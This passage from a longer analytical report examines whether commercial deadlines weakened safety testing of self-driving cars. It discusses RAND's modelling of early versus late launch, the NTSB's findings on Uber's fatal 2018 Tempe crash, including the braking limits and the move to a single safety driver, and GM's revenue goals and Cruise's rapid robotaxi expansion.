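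The arrangement still rewarded Cruise for being ready, and Cruise's own managers decided when it was ready. It also gave employees a personal interest in a launch. They generally can't sell their shares until the company is sold or listed. Wansley counts this as an advantage because it encourages them to build a product instead of pursuing interesting research. But a tester with such shares may be less keen to report a fault that would delay the launch by a year.

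Parent companies can also lose patience. Argo, which belonged mainly to Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022 after failing to raise more private money. Ford's finance chief complained that after more than five years the prospect of revenue was still "far out". Wansley points out that parent companies can abandon these businesses and lose only what they have invested. Managers of a self-driving unit who know this may feel much the same pressure to show progress as those at a start-up.

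Pressure from investors need not make testing worse. Wansley cites a 2021 news report, based on anonymous sources, that Waymo's outside investors had urged it to expand testing from the Phoenix suburbs to San Francisco, where it might build a real business. He considers this good advice. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive on, so the investors' commercial advice may have led Waymo to test its software more thoroughly.

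### What missed launch dates show

Testers seem to have been winning the argument with executives over when to launch self-driving cars. If executives could simply order a launch, they would probably meet more of their own deadlines, but Wansley notes that companies have repeatedly pushed back their dates for putting the cars into service. In 2017, RAND's researchers imagined customers lining up to buy self-driving cars in 2020. In 2026, companies were still running them almost entirely in their own fleets.

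But a missed date shows that safety testing held up the schedule only if the tests found a danger, and a company can miss a date for many other reasons. The software may have got stuck at so many junctions that it was clearly not ready, even without a safety test. A supplier may have delivered the sensors late, or a city may have held up a permit. The chief executive may have picked the date to impress investors without asking the engineers.

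A launch can also be late and still rushed. A company might promise a service for June 2024 and launch it in June 2026, even though its testers had asked for time until December 2026. Outsiders would see a two-year delay for safety, but the testers would have lost the last six months they asked for. Each missed date may make the next one harder to move, because investors who have forgiven two delays may not forgive a third.

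A long list of missed dates mostly shows that self-driving cars are difficult to build. A record linking a particular failed test to a particular postponement would be much better evidence for the companies. Waymo's statement that single events have blocked its releases is the right kind of evidence, though it comes from the company itself.

### Releasing cars before they are nearly perfect

Waiting does harm too, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known attempt to measure that harm. It compares allowing self-driving cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

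Their computer model projects road deaths decades ahead. It takes account of how much people drive, how quickly they switch to self-driving cars, how fast those cars improve and whether ordinary cars get safer as well. A stripped-down version of the calculation for a single year is

lives saved = *N* × *s* × *b*

where *N* is the number of deaths if humans did all the driving, *s* is the share of miles that self-driving cars drive, and *b* is how much safer they are. With 39,000 deaths a year, cars that drive 5% of the miles and are 10% safer would save 195 lives. Cars that drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer would save about 28,000. An early launch therefore saves few lives at first. Most of the benefit comes later, because Kalra and Groves expect cars to learn from the miles they drive and so to improve faster once many people use them.

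They ran 500 scenarios. An early launch saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them. RAND illustrates the result with two futures:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect, or about 90% safer | By 2035 | From the start |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
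| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting 20 years leads to 520,000 more deaths in this example, or 26,000 for each year of delay. At that rate, another six months of testing would lead to 13,000 more deaths, but only if it delayed the whole country's switch to self-driving cars. If one company keeps testing while its competitors expand, the delay leads to far fewer deaths, and it may lead to none if customers ride with a competitor. The study also compared release standards that would be met decades apart in some scenarios, while disputes between testers and executives are more often about weeks or months.

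The more serious problem is that the study assumes every car is at least 10% safer than a human driver when it goes on sale, whereas real testers have to find out whether it is. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement in the death rate would take 11 billion miles. Showing a 10% improvement by the same method would take roughly 50 billion, because smaller differences are harder to distinguish from chance. A hundred cars driving around the clock would need about 2,300 years to cover that distance. Even showing a 10% improvement in the injury rate would take around 700 million miles.

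So a company that thinks its car is 10% safer could easily be wrong. If the car is really 10% more dangerous, *b* becomes negative, and the same 5% of miles leads to 195 extra deaths a year. Companies have to rely on simulation, track tests and engineering judgement to avoid this mistake, and critics say deadlines weaken all three. The study therefore gives companies a good reason not to wait for perfection, but it doesn't justify cutting short the tests that show whether a car has passed the lower bar.

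Kalra told RAND that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. Because of the risk of a backlash, she thought the right time to release the cars was probably when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) found no standard way to define safety. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder and the president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and said that he had no influence on the work.

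Since then, some cars have built up a record on the road. *Regulating Robotaxis* accepts that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers in routine driving, but says it is too early to judge deaths. This makes RAND's assumption more believable for Waymo in 2026, but Waymo's record isn't evidence about other companies' cars, and Waymo didn't have that record when it first removed the driver.

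### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that companies want to launch early and that crashes are expensive. They disagree about which consideration wins when a test goes badly and the launch is close. Evidence could settle much of this:

- **When a car fails a test shortly before launch, does the company move the date or lower the target?** Dated test plans and minutes would show which one changed. Critics need cases in which the target fell without a good technical reason, and defenders need cases in which the launch moved.
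- **Do companies test less when they run short of money?** The best comparison is a single company before and after its funding dries up. Older industries with hundreds of firms and long accident records allow a larger one.
- **Does a rich parent protect testers or give them another deadline?** If the parent fixed its revenue forecast before the testers reported, and then refused to change it, the money did not buy them much patience.
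- **Does liability change what engineers do?** Companies that accept responsibility for crashes should test more thoroughly than similar companies that leave it with drivers. If they differ only in their contracts and insurance, the threat of lawsuits is doing less than its supporters hope.
- **Are newly released cars already safer than human drivers?** Crash records for the first months of each release, on comparable roads, would test the assumption behind *The Enemy of Good*. They would have to cover the companies that hurried as well as those that waited.

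## Uber: whether preparing a ride for the chief executive changed the testing

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had planned to ride in one of the cars the next month. Employees later told reporters that the self-driving unit's leaders had cared more about impressing him than about warnings that the cars were unsafe. The crash is unusually well documented because the NTSB investigated it for 20 months and employees leaked emails from the months before it.

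### The crash

Uber set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015. By 2018 the unit employed more than 1,000 people and kept 40 modified Volvos in Tempe. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car that hit Herzberg was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and the car was going about 44 mph, just under the speed limit.

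The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software then reclassified her repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
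| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Uber's software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

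The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

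### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's engineers had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and allowed it to increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a crash required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and held back its braking for one second. It used the second to check that the hazard was real and to give the safety driver time to take over, but it did not alert the driver.

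After the one-second delay, the car braked if it could still prevent the crash within its braking limits. If it could not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It did not brake hard to reduce the force of a crash it could no longer avoid. In Tempe, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and did not respond until 0.2 seconds before.

Early accounts described a simpler braking rule. Streetsblog LA (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary report, in which Uber said it did not enable emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report shows that the car could brake quite hard by itself, but only after a delay and not when a crash was certain.

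The NTSB's speed readings give a rough idea of how much these rules mattered. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, travelling at 43 mph, when the software recognised the emergency. If it had begun to brake immediately, with the braking building up at a rate *j*, its speed after *t* seconds would have fallen by

½ × *j* × *t*² = ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph

The car would therefore have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the build-up from 5 to 20. With that limit and no pause, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, a speed that pedestrians are much more likely to survive. Removing the pause alone would have done little. The software's slowness to work out where she was going was the more serious failure.

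Both rules also made the ride smoother. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted by Streetsblog LA, explained that a more cautious car slams on its brakes unnecessarily more often. Uber told the NTSB that it used the pause to keep false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 versions of Herzberg's path. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash with a dummy on a closed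 course and found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

Within nine months of the crash, Uber's engineers had solved the problem. By December 2018 they had changed the radar frequency and settled which system had priority, and Uber left Volvo's braking on. The NTSB did not say whether a lack of time had kept the engineers from solving it earlier.

### What the NTSB found about the organisation

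Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each test car. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over, and the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, after installing a tablet that made recording easier.

The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection. The lone driver had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or serve as a reminder to pay attention. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

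Uber filmed its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, although she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

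The unit also had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled safety as well, with no experience in safety management. Uber replied that its policies and engineering practices amounted to a safety plan, according to TechYes (2019), but acknowledged that it had no formal one.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It said Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture, meaning that in practice leaders and staff did not put safety ahead of other goals. It also blamed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which it thought methamphetamine may have influenced.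 It asked regulators to review companies' safety plans.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", ISHN reported. He did not say what the top priority was. The NTSB's final report does not mention Khosrowshahi's ride or a launch date, and it does not attribute any testing decision to cost.

Two details come close to showing that preparing the ride changed the testing. Uber told investigators that using one safety driver per car allowed it to put more test cars on the road. And according to a footnote, "timing constraints" led some drivers to do their first week of training at their home station instead of in Pittsburgh. Vasquez, the safety driver in the crash, did hers in Tempe, but the NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor.

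The NTSB did not mention pressure, but this is only weak evidence that there was none, because its investigators could establish that one driver was less safe than two without finding out why managers wanted more cars. Critics have to rely on journalists and their sources for evidence of the motive.

### The planned ride

In March 2018, the New York Times reported that Khosrowshahi had considered closing Uber's self-driving unit after taking over the company in August 2017. He decided to keep it, and employees hoped to show him progress during a ride in April, according to Matousek's summary of the report for Business Insider, *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride*.

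Uber's team had little to show the chief executive, because its cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention. In California in 2017, Waymo reported more than 5,500 miles per intervention and General Motors more than 1,200. At Uber's target rate, a safety driver would have taken over about six times in every seven laps of the Tempe route. Companies drive on different roads and count interventions differently, but those differences would hardly explain a gap of several hundred to one between Waymo and Uber.

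Uber also planned to start a self-driving service for customers in Arizona by December 2018, according to Times reporting cited in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). Eric Meyhofer, who led the unit, told The New Yorker that Uber's question was whether it could build a self-driving car quickly and cheaply enough to solve the company's revenue problems, according to Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car*. He had also told the Associated Press that Uber would remove its safety drivers only once the cars were proven safe.

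Business Insider published the fullest account of the pressure in November 2018, drawing on interviews with seven current and former employees and details from internal emails and meeting notes. The employees were anonymous, but the documents make their story more credible. The employees said the unit's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would shut it down. Senior engineers earned more than $400,000 a year and directors about $1 million, so they had a lot to lose. Meyhofer liked to say that the unit needed to "sizzle", and staff called the planned trip "Dara's ride".

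Several employees said that bonuses rewarded people for reaching milestones fast, whether or not they had tested carefully. One former engineer blamed the bonuses for all the bad behaviour in the unit. Uber replied that only a few people had received these bonuses and that it had since abolished them.

In November 2017 a member of the product team sent engineers a document asking for measures of the passenger's experience and setting a goal of at most one "bad experience" per ride. The goal applied to a big public demonstration that the unit planned for the end of the year, apparently 2018, not to Khosrowshahi's ride in April. Some employees nevertheless believed that leaders wanted a smooth ride for him too, so that the car would seem more advanced than it was.

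Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. This looks like the origin of the one-second pause that the NTSB described, since the engineers wrote that it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions". A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

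The engineers gave safety as their reason for turning off hard braking, although the two-day gap could suggest that they did it to please passengers. They wrote at the time that sudden manoeuvres could cause a crash if the safety driver did not take over in time and other motorists were not paying attention. They had reason to worry about this. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of Uber's car. Uber had also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that same month, so nobody outside the company would have noticed a smoother ride until the demonstrations.

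One employee pointed out to Business Insider that gentler braking might also make the ride smoother. The engineers may well have considered both benefits, or written down only the more respectable one. Without an email that gives the comfort goal as a reason, the emails show only that the goal came earlier.

The safety argument had a serious weakness, though, because it depended on an alert human driver and Uber had taken the second person out of the cars only weeks earlier.

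Two unnamed sources told The Information that Uber had also "tuned" its emergency braking to react less to unidentified objects. That resembles the kind of change critics fear before a demonstration. The NTSB explained the software's failure to react to Herzberg differently, saying that it lost her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. No public document about the tuning is as strong evidence as the engineers' email, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

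### Why Uber used one safety driver

The removal of the second employee is more clearly connected to the launch. According to the Times, Uber made the change around October 2017 as it prepared to launch a service "as quickly as possible". Some employees warned managers that a person working alone might not stay alert for long periods. Uber's total test mileage grew from one million miles in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash. Business Insider's sources also said the change let Uber log more miles without hiring more drivers.

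Uber told Matousek that it had made the change slowly and that the second person's job had been to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe. It still used two people when it needed detailed notes. Uber's description of the job is fair, and the new tablet had made note-taking simpler. But a passenger assigned to watch how the car drives will also tend to notice when the driver is watching television. Managers could have believed they were cutting only a clerical task if employees had not told them otherwise.

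Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, suggested in a separate statement that Uber had removed the second person from its test cars because the cars were performing as well as expected or better. If he is right, managers were overconfident but not necessarily in a hurry. He cited no performance figures, and his account is hard to reconcile with the Times report that the cars were having trouble going 13 miles without help.

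Managers may also have valued miles for their own sake. In its November 2018 safety report, Uber conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Business Insider explained that the unit, like the rest of the industry, had treated miles driven without human help as a sign of better software, which could discourage drivers from taking over when they should. The admission is credible because Uber had no reason to invent it. Such incentives do not explain Vasquez's behaviour, since she did not see Herzberg until it was too late.

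Bad management could explain some of these decisions even without a deadline. An engineer who had worked closely with Meyhofer said that teams duplicated each other's work and did not know when another team had disabled a feature or when a feature had failed on the test track. Other employees said that simulation was almost nonexistent and track testing was disorganised. Uber hired an experienced simulation engineer in February 2018, a month before the crash, which suggests that it knew its simulation was weak and was trying to improve it.

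### Robbie Miller's warning

On March 13, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation who had previously worked on Google's self-driving project, sent an 890-word email to Meyhofer and six other executives and lawyers, including the head of software. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* revealed the email in December 2018.

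Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the safety drivers or the software. A car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and one had driven along a sidewalk. He complained that managers had ignored the sidewalk incident until he raised it, and wrote that Waymo might have grounded its entire fleet for weeks over something similar. He also thought Uber had not properly vetted or trained several of its drivers.

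Smart Cities Dive reported that his proposals included better training and more than one person in each car. He also thought that Uber could get the safety data it needed with up to 85% fewer cars, which in Tempe would have meant six cars instead of 40. If he was right, most of the fleet's driving put the public in danger and taught engineers little. Some safety drivers similarly complained to colleagues that they were driving in circles and that their feedback changed nothing.

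Miller's email is more credible than most leaks because he signed it, he wrote it before anybody had died, and The Information checked its claims with 15 former and five current employees, according to Gizmodo. His numbers are less certain. He wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, which would be about 14 cases that month. Uber's records list only 37 incidents in 18 months, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car. Miller may have included damage from manual driving, or scrapes that Uber did not count as incidents.

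The executives reportedly did not reply, although Miller's superior told him the team would look into the matter. According to Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, Uber later said its safety review after the crash had covered Miller's points. Uber could have grounded the cars in an afternoon, although five days was too short for a new training programme.

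Miller's email is weaker evidence for the argument about deadlines than its timing suggests. He criticised drivers, software and managers' indifference, and called for "a culture rooted in safety". He gave the executives good reason to think that the testing was dangerous, but he did not show that preparing for Khosrowshahi's ride was the cause.

### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later, and in May Uber closed its Arizona programme for good, according to Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018). Khosrowshahi had cancelled his April visit to Phoenix, and Uber said the cancellation had nothing to do with the crash.

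Road tests resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it braked without the one-second pause, even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and missed Herzberg.

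Uber also created a safety department and made its operational safety and training teams independent of the people who developed and tested the cars. It began building a safety management system (formal arrangements for finding, assessing, reducing and checking risks), which it expected to finish in 2024.

The unit made these changes while still under pressure to show results. In September 2018 its leaders heard that they needed to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to meeting documents that Business Insider saw. Uber resumed testing on 20 December, under much stricter rules. The deadline evidently did not make it test carelessly, at least while the NTSB was investigating and Pennsylvania had to authorise its return.

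A month after the crash, Khosrowshahi said that Uber remained "absolutely committed" to self-driving cars, according to Automotive World. In December 2020 Uber, seeking profit, agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora. Tech Brew (2023) reported that Khosrowshahi later listed autonomous technology among the activities that "just weren't core to what Uber does". The employees who had feared for the unit's future were right that Uber's support had limits.

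### Which of the four links hold

The evidence differs for the two decisions that matter most.

| Link | Limits on hard braking | One safety driver per car |
|---|---|---|
| There was pressure | Established by documents that set a comfort goal | Well supported by reports of a planned launch and a push for miles |
| It changed a decision about testing | Not established; the engineers gave safety as their reason | Probable; Uber confirmed that it wanted more test cars |
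| Testing became weaker | Established by the NTSB, in the sense of more dangerous | Established by the NTSB, in the same sense |
| Harm followed | Probable, though slower software did more of the damage | Probable; the NTSB found that it worsened the effects of poor supervision, but did not list it as a contributing factor |

Uber could have learned more from its tests with one safety driver per car than with two, while exposing other road users to more risk, so calling the testing "weaker" needs qualifying. Testing 40 cars with one driver each may reveal more software faults than testing 20 cars with two each, because the cars cover twice as many miles. Miller's estimate that a much smaller fleet would have been enough suggests that Uber learned little from the extra miles, but it is one manager's opinion.

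The ride for Khosrowshahi is the best-known part of the story but has the least support as a cause. The documented comfort goal was for another event, and no published email mentions his visit as a reason to change a test. There is much stronger support for the broader claim that Uber's hurry to launch a service led it to remove the second operator, who might have prevented Herzberg's death. But there is no available record of the discussions in September and October 2017, when managers heard the objections to using one driver and went ahead.

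## GM and Cruise: whether a parent company's growth plan set the pace of launch

Cruise's parent company, General Motors (GM), was counting on it for growth, whereas Uber's self-driving unit worried that its parent would close it. In October 2021 GM, which owned about 80% of San Francisco-based Cruise, told investors that it would double its yearly revenue by 2030, with Cruise bringing in $50 billion. Cruise had not yet charged anyone for a driverless ride. Two years later one of its robotaxis ran over an injured woman and dragged her about 20 feet, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis.

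### The $50 billion promise

In 2016, GM bought Cruise, which had about 40 engineers. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, later sent GM's president, Dan Ammann, to run it. Ammann had a leading part in GM's investor day in October 2021. GM planned to double its revenue, which had averaged about $140 billion a year, according to Business Journal Daily's *GM Sets to Double Revenue, Lead US in Electric Vehicle Sales*. Transport Topics' *Cruise CEO Dan Ammann Abruptly Leaves* reported that Ammann said Cruise alone could supply at least $50 billion of the increase. This was more than a third of the planned growth, and at least twice the $20 billion to $25 billion that GM expected from software and services.

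He also showed a chart of an "exponential Cruise fleet ramp" that reached a million or more cars by 2030. He said little about the target, but a spokesman told reporters "that's where the company believes it can be", according to RTTNews' *General Motors' Cruise To Launch 1 Mln Self-driving Cars By 2030* (2021). Billy Riggs, in *On GM & Cruise*, did not think the revenue claims entirely unfounded, but said they probably assumed that Cruise would expand at full speed and soon have the Origin, a van-like robotaxi with no steering wheel.

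Cruise's own chief executive presented these numbers, so GM did not simply impose them. But once they were part of GM's growth plan, a delay at Cruise would also make GM fall short of its forecast, and Barra would have to explain the shortfall to shareholders.

### The dismissal of Dan Ammann

Ammann had competed with Barra for the top job at GM, and they worked closely together after she got it. By late 2021 they disagreed about what Cruise was for. Bloomberg gave the fullest account of the dispute, relying mostly on unnamed people who knew about the events. Barra and GM's board wanted Cruise's technology in luxury Cadillacs, other cars for private buyers and electric delivery vans, as well as in robotaxis. Ammann was willing to do all this eventually but wanted to get the taxi business going first.

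He also wanted to list Cruise on the stock market soon, because shares would help it recruit scarce engineers. A listing would have given Cruise outside shareholders whose interests GM would have to consider. Barra preferred to keep Cruise in-house.

Ammann had a personal reason to want Cruise to go public. If GM sold Cruise or took it public, he would receive about $25.6 million in restricted stock and 101,000 warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). Bloomberg took these terms to mean that GM's board wanted to list Cruise eventually, but not soon.

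At a Cruise board meeting on November 2, Barra made it clear there would be no listing, and she left thinking she had settled the matter. But Ammann kept arguing for a listing, and on December 16 she called and dismissed him.

Nobody has reported that either of them was arguing about safety. Neither asked for a slower robotaxi launch, and Ammann wanted to put robotaxis first. Their plans could still have affected safety testing, though neither was clearly better for it. A city taxi, a Cadillac on a motorway and a delivery van have different operating limits, so each needs its own safety validation, and Ammann's plan would have let testers concentrate on the taxi. But the stock market listing he wanted would have exposed Cruise to the share-price pressure that Koopman and other critics worry about.

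The dispute does show how much control GM had. Bloomberg reported that Ammann increasingly needed GM's approval even to start preparing for robotaxis in other cities. If that requirement continued after he left, GM must have agreed to the expansion that followed.

### Ninety days to a new city

Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt at first refused the job of chief executive, then took it on an interim basis and stayed. Within two months of Ammann's departure, Cruise was putting robotaxis on San Francisco's streets over the objections of some of its staff, according to Jessica Mathews's *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup...* (2024). Cruise had already applied under Ammann for permission to charge for driverless rides, and GM's president said when Ammann left that the schedule had not changed, so the change of leadership may not explain the timing of the launch.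 Cruise started charging in June 2022.

In September, Vogt told a Goldman Sachs conference that Cruise would begin driverless rides in Phoenix and Austin within 90 days, whereas San Francisco had taken 33 months (Wessling, 2022, *Cruise expanding robotaxi service to 2 more cities*). The comparison somewhat exaggerates the hurry, because the 33 months included waiting for California's permits. Other states require much less, and Cruise could reuse most of the software.

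The new services started before the end of the year and were small. In Austin the cars drove from 10 p.m. to 5:30 a.m., five nights a week, and in Phoenix they kept to parts of one suburb on weekday evenings. The passengers were friends and relatives of employees, according to Transport Topics' *GM's Cruise Expands Robotaxi Service Despite Federal Safety Probe*. A company with a fixed date can reduce its testing or the scale of its launch, and Cruise did at least some of the latter.

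Cruise then expanded faster. By August 2023 it had announced testing in 14 cities, and Vogt had told GM's shareholders that Cruise was on a path of "exponential growth", according to Axios' *Robotaxis hit the accelerator in growing list of cities nationwide* (2023). In October, Cruise had about 400 driverless cars, half of them in San Francisco.

Cruise's revenue goals help explain the rush. Hyunjoo Jin of Reuters reported that Vogt was aiming for $1 billion in revenue by 2025. The date appears elsewhere as "in 2025" or "by the end of 2025", but all the reports seem to mean revenue for that year. One former employee also told Mathews about an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023.

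Some rough arithmetic shows how large a fleet these goals required. Cruise charged an average of $10.50 for a ride in San Francisco. If each car gave 20 rides a day, which is an assumption, the goals work out as follows:

| Goal | Rides per day | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million a year by the end of 2023 | 39,000 | 2,000 |
| $1 billion in 2025 | 261,000 | 13,000 |
| $50 billion in 2030 | 13 million | 650,000 |

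Longer rides or paid deliveries would reduce these numbers, but Cruise would still have had to add thousands of cars within two years to meet its goals. With 400 cars, it would have needed about 98 rides per car per day to earn money at the 2023 rate. The goals therefore required fast expansion, though in principle a company can expand quickly and still test well.

### Whether GM or Vogt was in a hurry

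GM's spending on Cruise averaged $588 million a quarter in the year before the crash, 42% more than a year earlier, according to The New York Times' *Cruise Grew Fast and Angered Regulators. Now It's Dealing With the Fallout* (2023). Cruise also had a $5 billion credit line from GM's lending arm, so it was in a very different position from Koopman's hypothetical start-up, which was a month from failure. But according to Axios' *Cruise, Waymo push robotaxis amid doubts about self-driving tech* (2022), both leading companies were under pressure to prove they could make money, and could do so only by growing quickly.

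Two former employees told Mathews about an "undertone" at Cruise that GM was watching. One summed it up as "GM expects us to produce" and added that Waymo, the main competitor, was better. GM could watch Cruise through its board, which Barra chaired. GM executives held four of the seven seats, and Cruise frequently reported its mileage to the board. GM's head of product safety also met Cruise's leaders regularly, so not all of the contact was about growth.

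Vogt had his own reasons to hurry. Former employees told The New York Times that he wanted to enter as many markets as quickly as possible because he believed that speed would save lives. One of them told Mathews that he talked about drunk-driving deaths at almost every company meeting. His reasoning resembles RAND's argument for releasing cars before they are perfect, which holds only if the cars are already safer than human drivers. He also wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. Company insiders blamed Cruise's troubles less on GM than on a culture, led by Vogt, that put speed before safety.

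GM's growth forecast and Kyle Vogt's own preferences both pushed Cruise to expand quickly, so their effects are hard to separate. A more cautious chief executive would eventually have clashed with GM's forecast, but Vogt did not want to go slowly. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) describes Cruise's expansion as a "Silicon Valley-style blitz", in contrast with Waymo's caution. Waymo also had a parent company, so having one doesn't explain the difference. Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader* points out that Alphabet had much more money than GM and that its founders could fund Waymo for as long as they liked.

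### What Cruise knew about its cars' faults

The cars had visible problems from the start of paid service. In June 2022, one collided with a speeding Toyota Prius, and Cruise later recalled the software. That month, about a dozen Cruise cars also stopped in one intersection and blocked traffic for hours. Vogt called these events rarities. He said that how fast GM could build cars, not safety, limited expansion, according to Transport Topics' *GM's Cruise Pushes Past Glitches to Map Robotaxi Expansion*.

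In December Vogt pointed out that Cruise had driven 700,000 miles with few accidents and no deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 700,000 miles without a death rules out only death rates above about 430 per 100 million miles, roughly 400 times the human rate. Cruise's record was therefore almost no evidence about deaths, although it was better evidence about minor crashes.

The most direct claim that commercial pressure affected safety at Cruise comes from an anonymous letter. In May 2022, somebody who claimed to work there wrote to California's Public Utilities Commission that employees generally did not think Cruise was ready to launch. The writer added that "there is fear of admitting this because of expectations from leadership and investors", according to The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*. Critics expect employees to soften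 bad news in this way when they face a deadline. But the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, could not confirm that the writer worked at Cruise, according to Smart Cities Dive.

The letter also said that cars regularly got stuck, alone or in clusters, until staff came to retrieve them. The blocked intersection a month later makes that claim more believable. InsideEVs reported that Cruise responded with a survey of about 2,000 employees, 94% of whom agreed that safety was a top priority there. The survey didn't address the complaint, since employees can believe that their company values safety and still think it is launching too early.

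Former employees interviewed by Mathews disagreed about this. One said that the cars "were not ready" and that staff had told the company so. This person thought Cruise's internal database contained too many "unwanted public interactions", such as cars that froze in the middle of a four-way stop. The cars also had trouble detecting objects close to the ground, and employees joked that one might run over the mayor's cat.

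Another former employee said that Cruise had "thoroughly tested" the cars before the 2022 launch. The preparation included billions of simulated miles, runs on private roads and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. After the launch, Cruise would shrink the fleet or stop it completely because of small problems. If that is right, testers could still hold the cars back in 2022.

The two accounts may describe different periods. Several people told Mathews that Vogt became intensely focused on growth in 2023. One said Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Waymo, by comparison, has three levels of review, at least on paper. If Cruise's chief executive was deciding alone at night, its testers had much less chance to stop a launch. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, and Vogt declined to comment.

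The New York Times reported that after the Prius crash, which happened in a bus lane, some people at Cruise proposed keeping the cars off streets with bus lanes for a while. Vogt vetoed the idea because he thought the cars had to keep driving on those streets to master them. Cruise later changed its software to make such crashes less likely.

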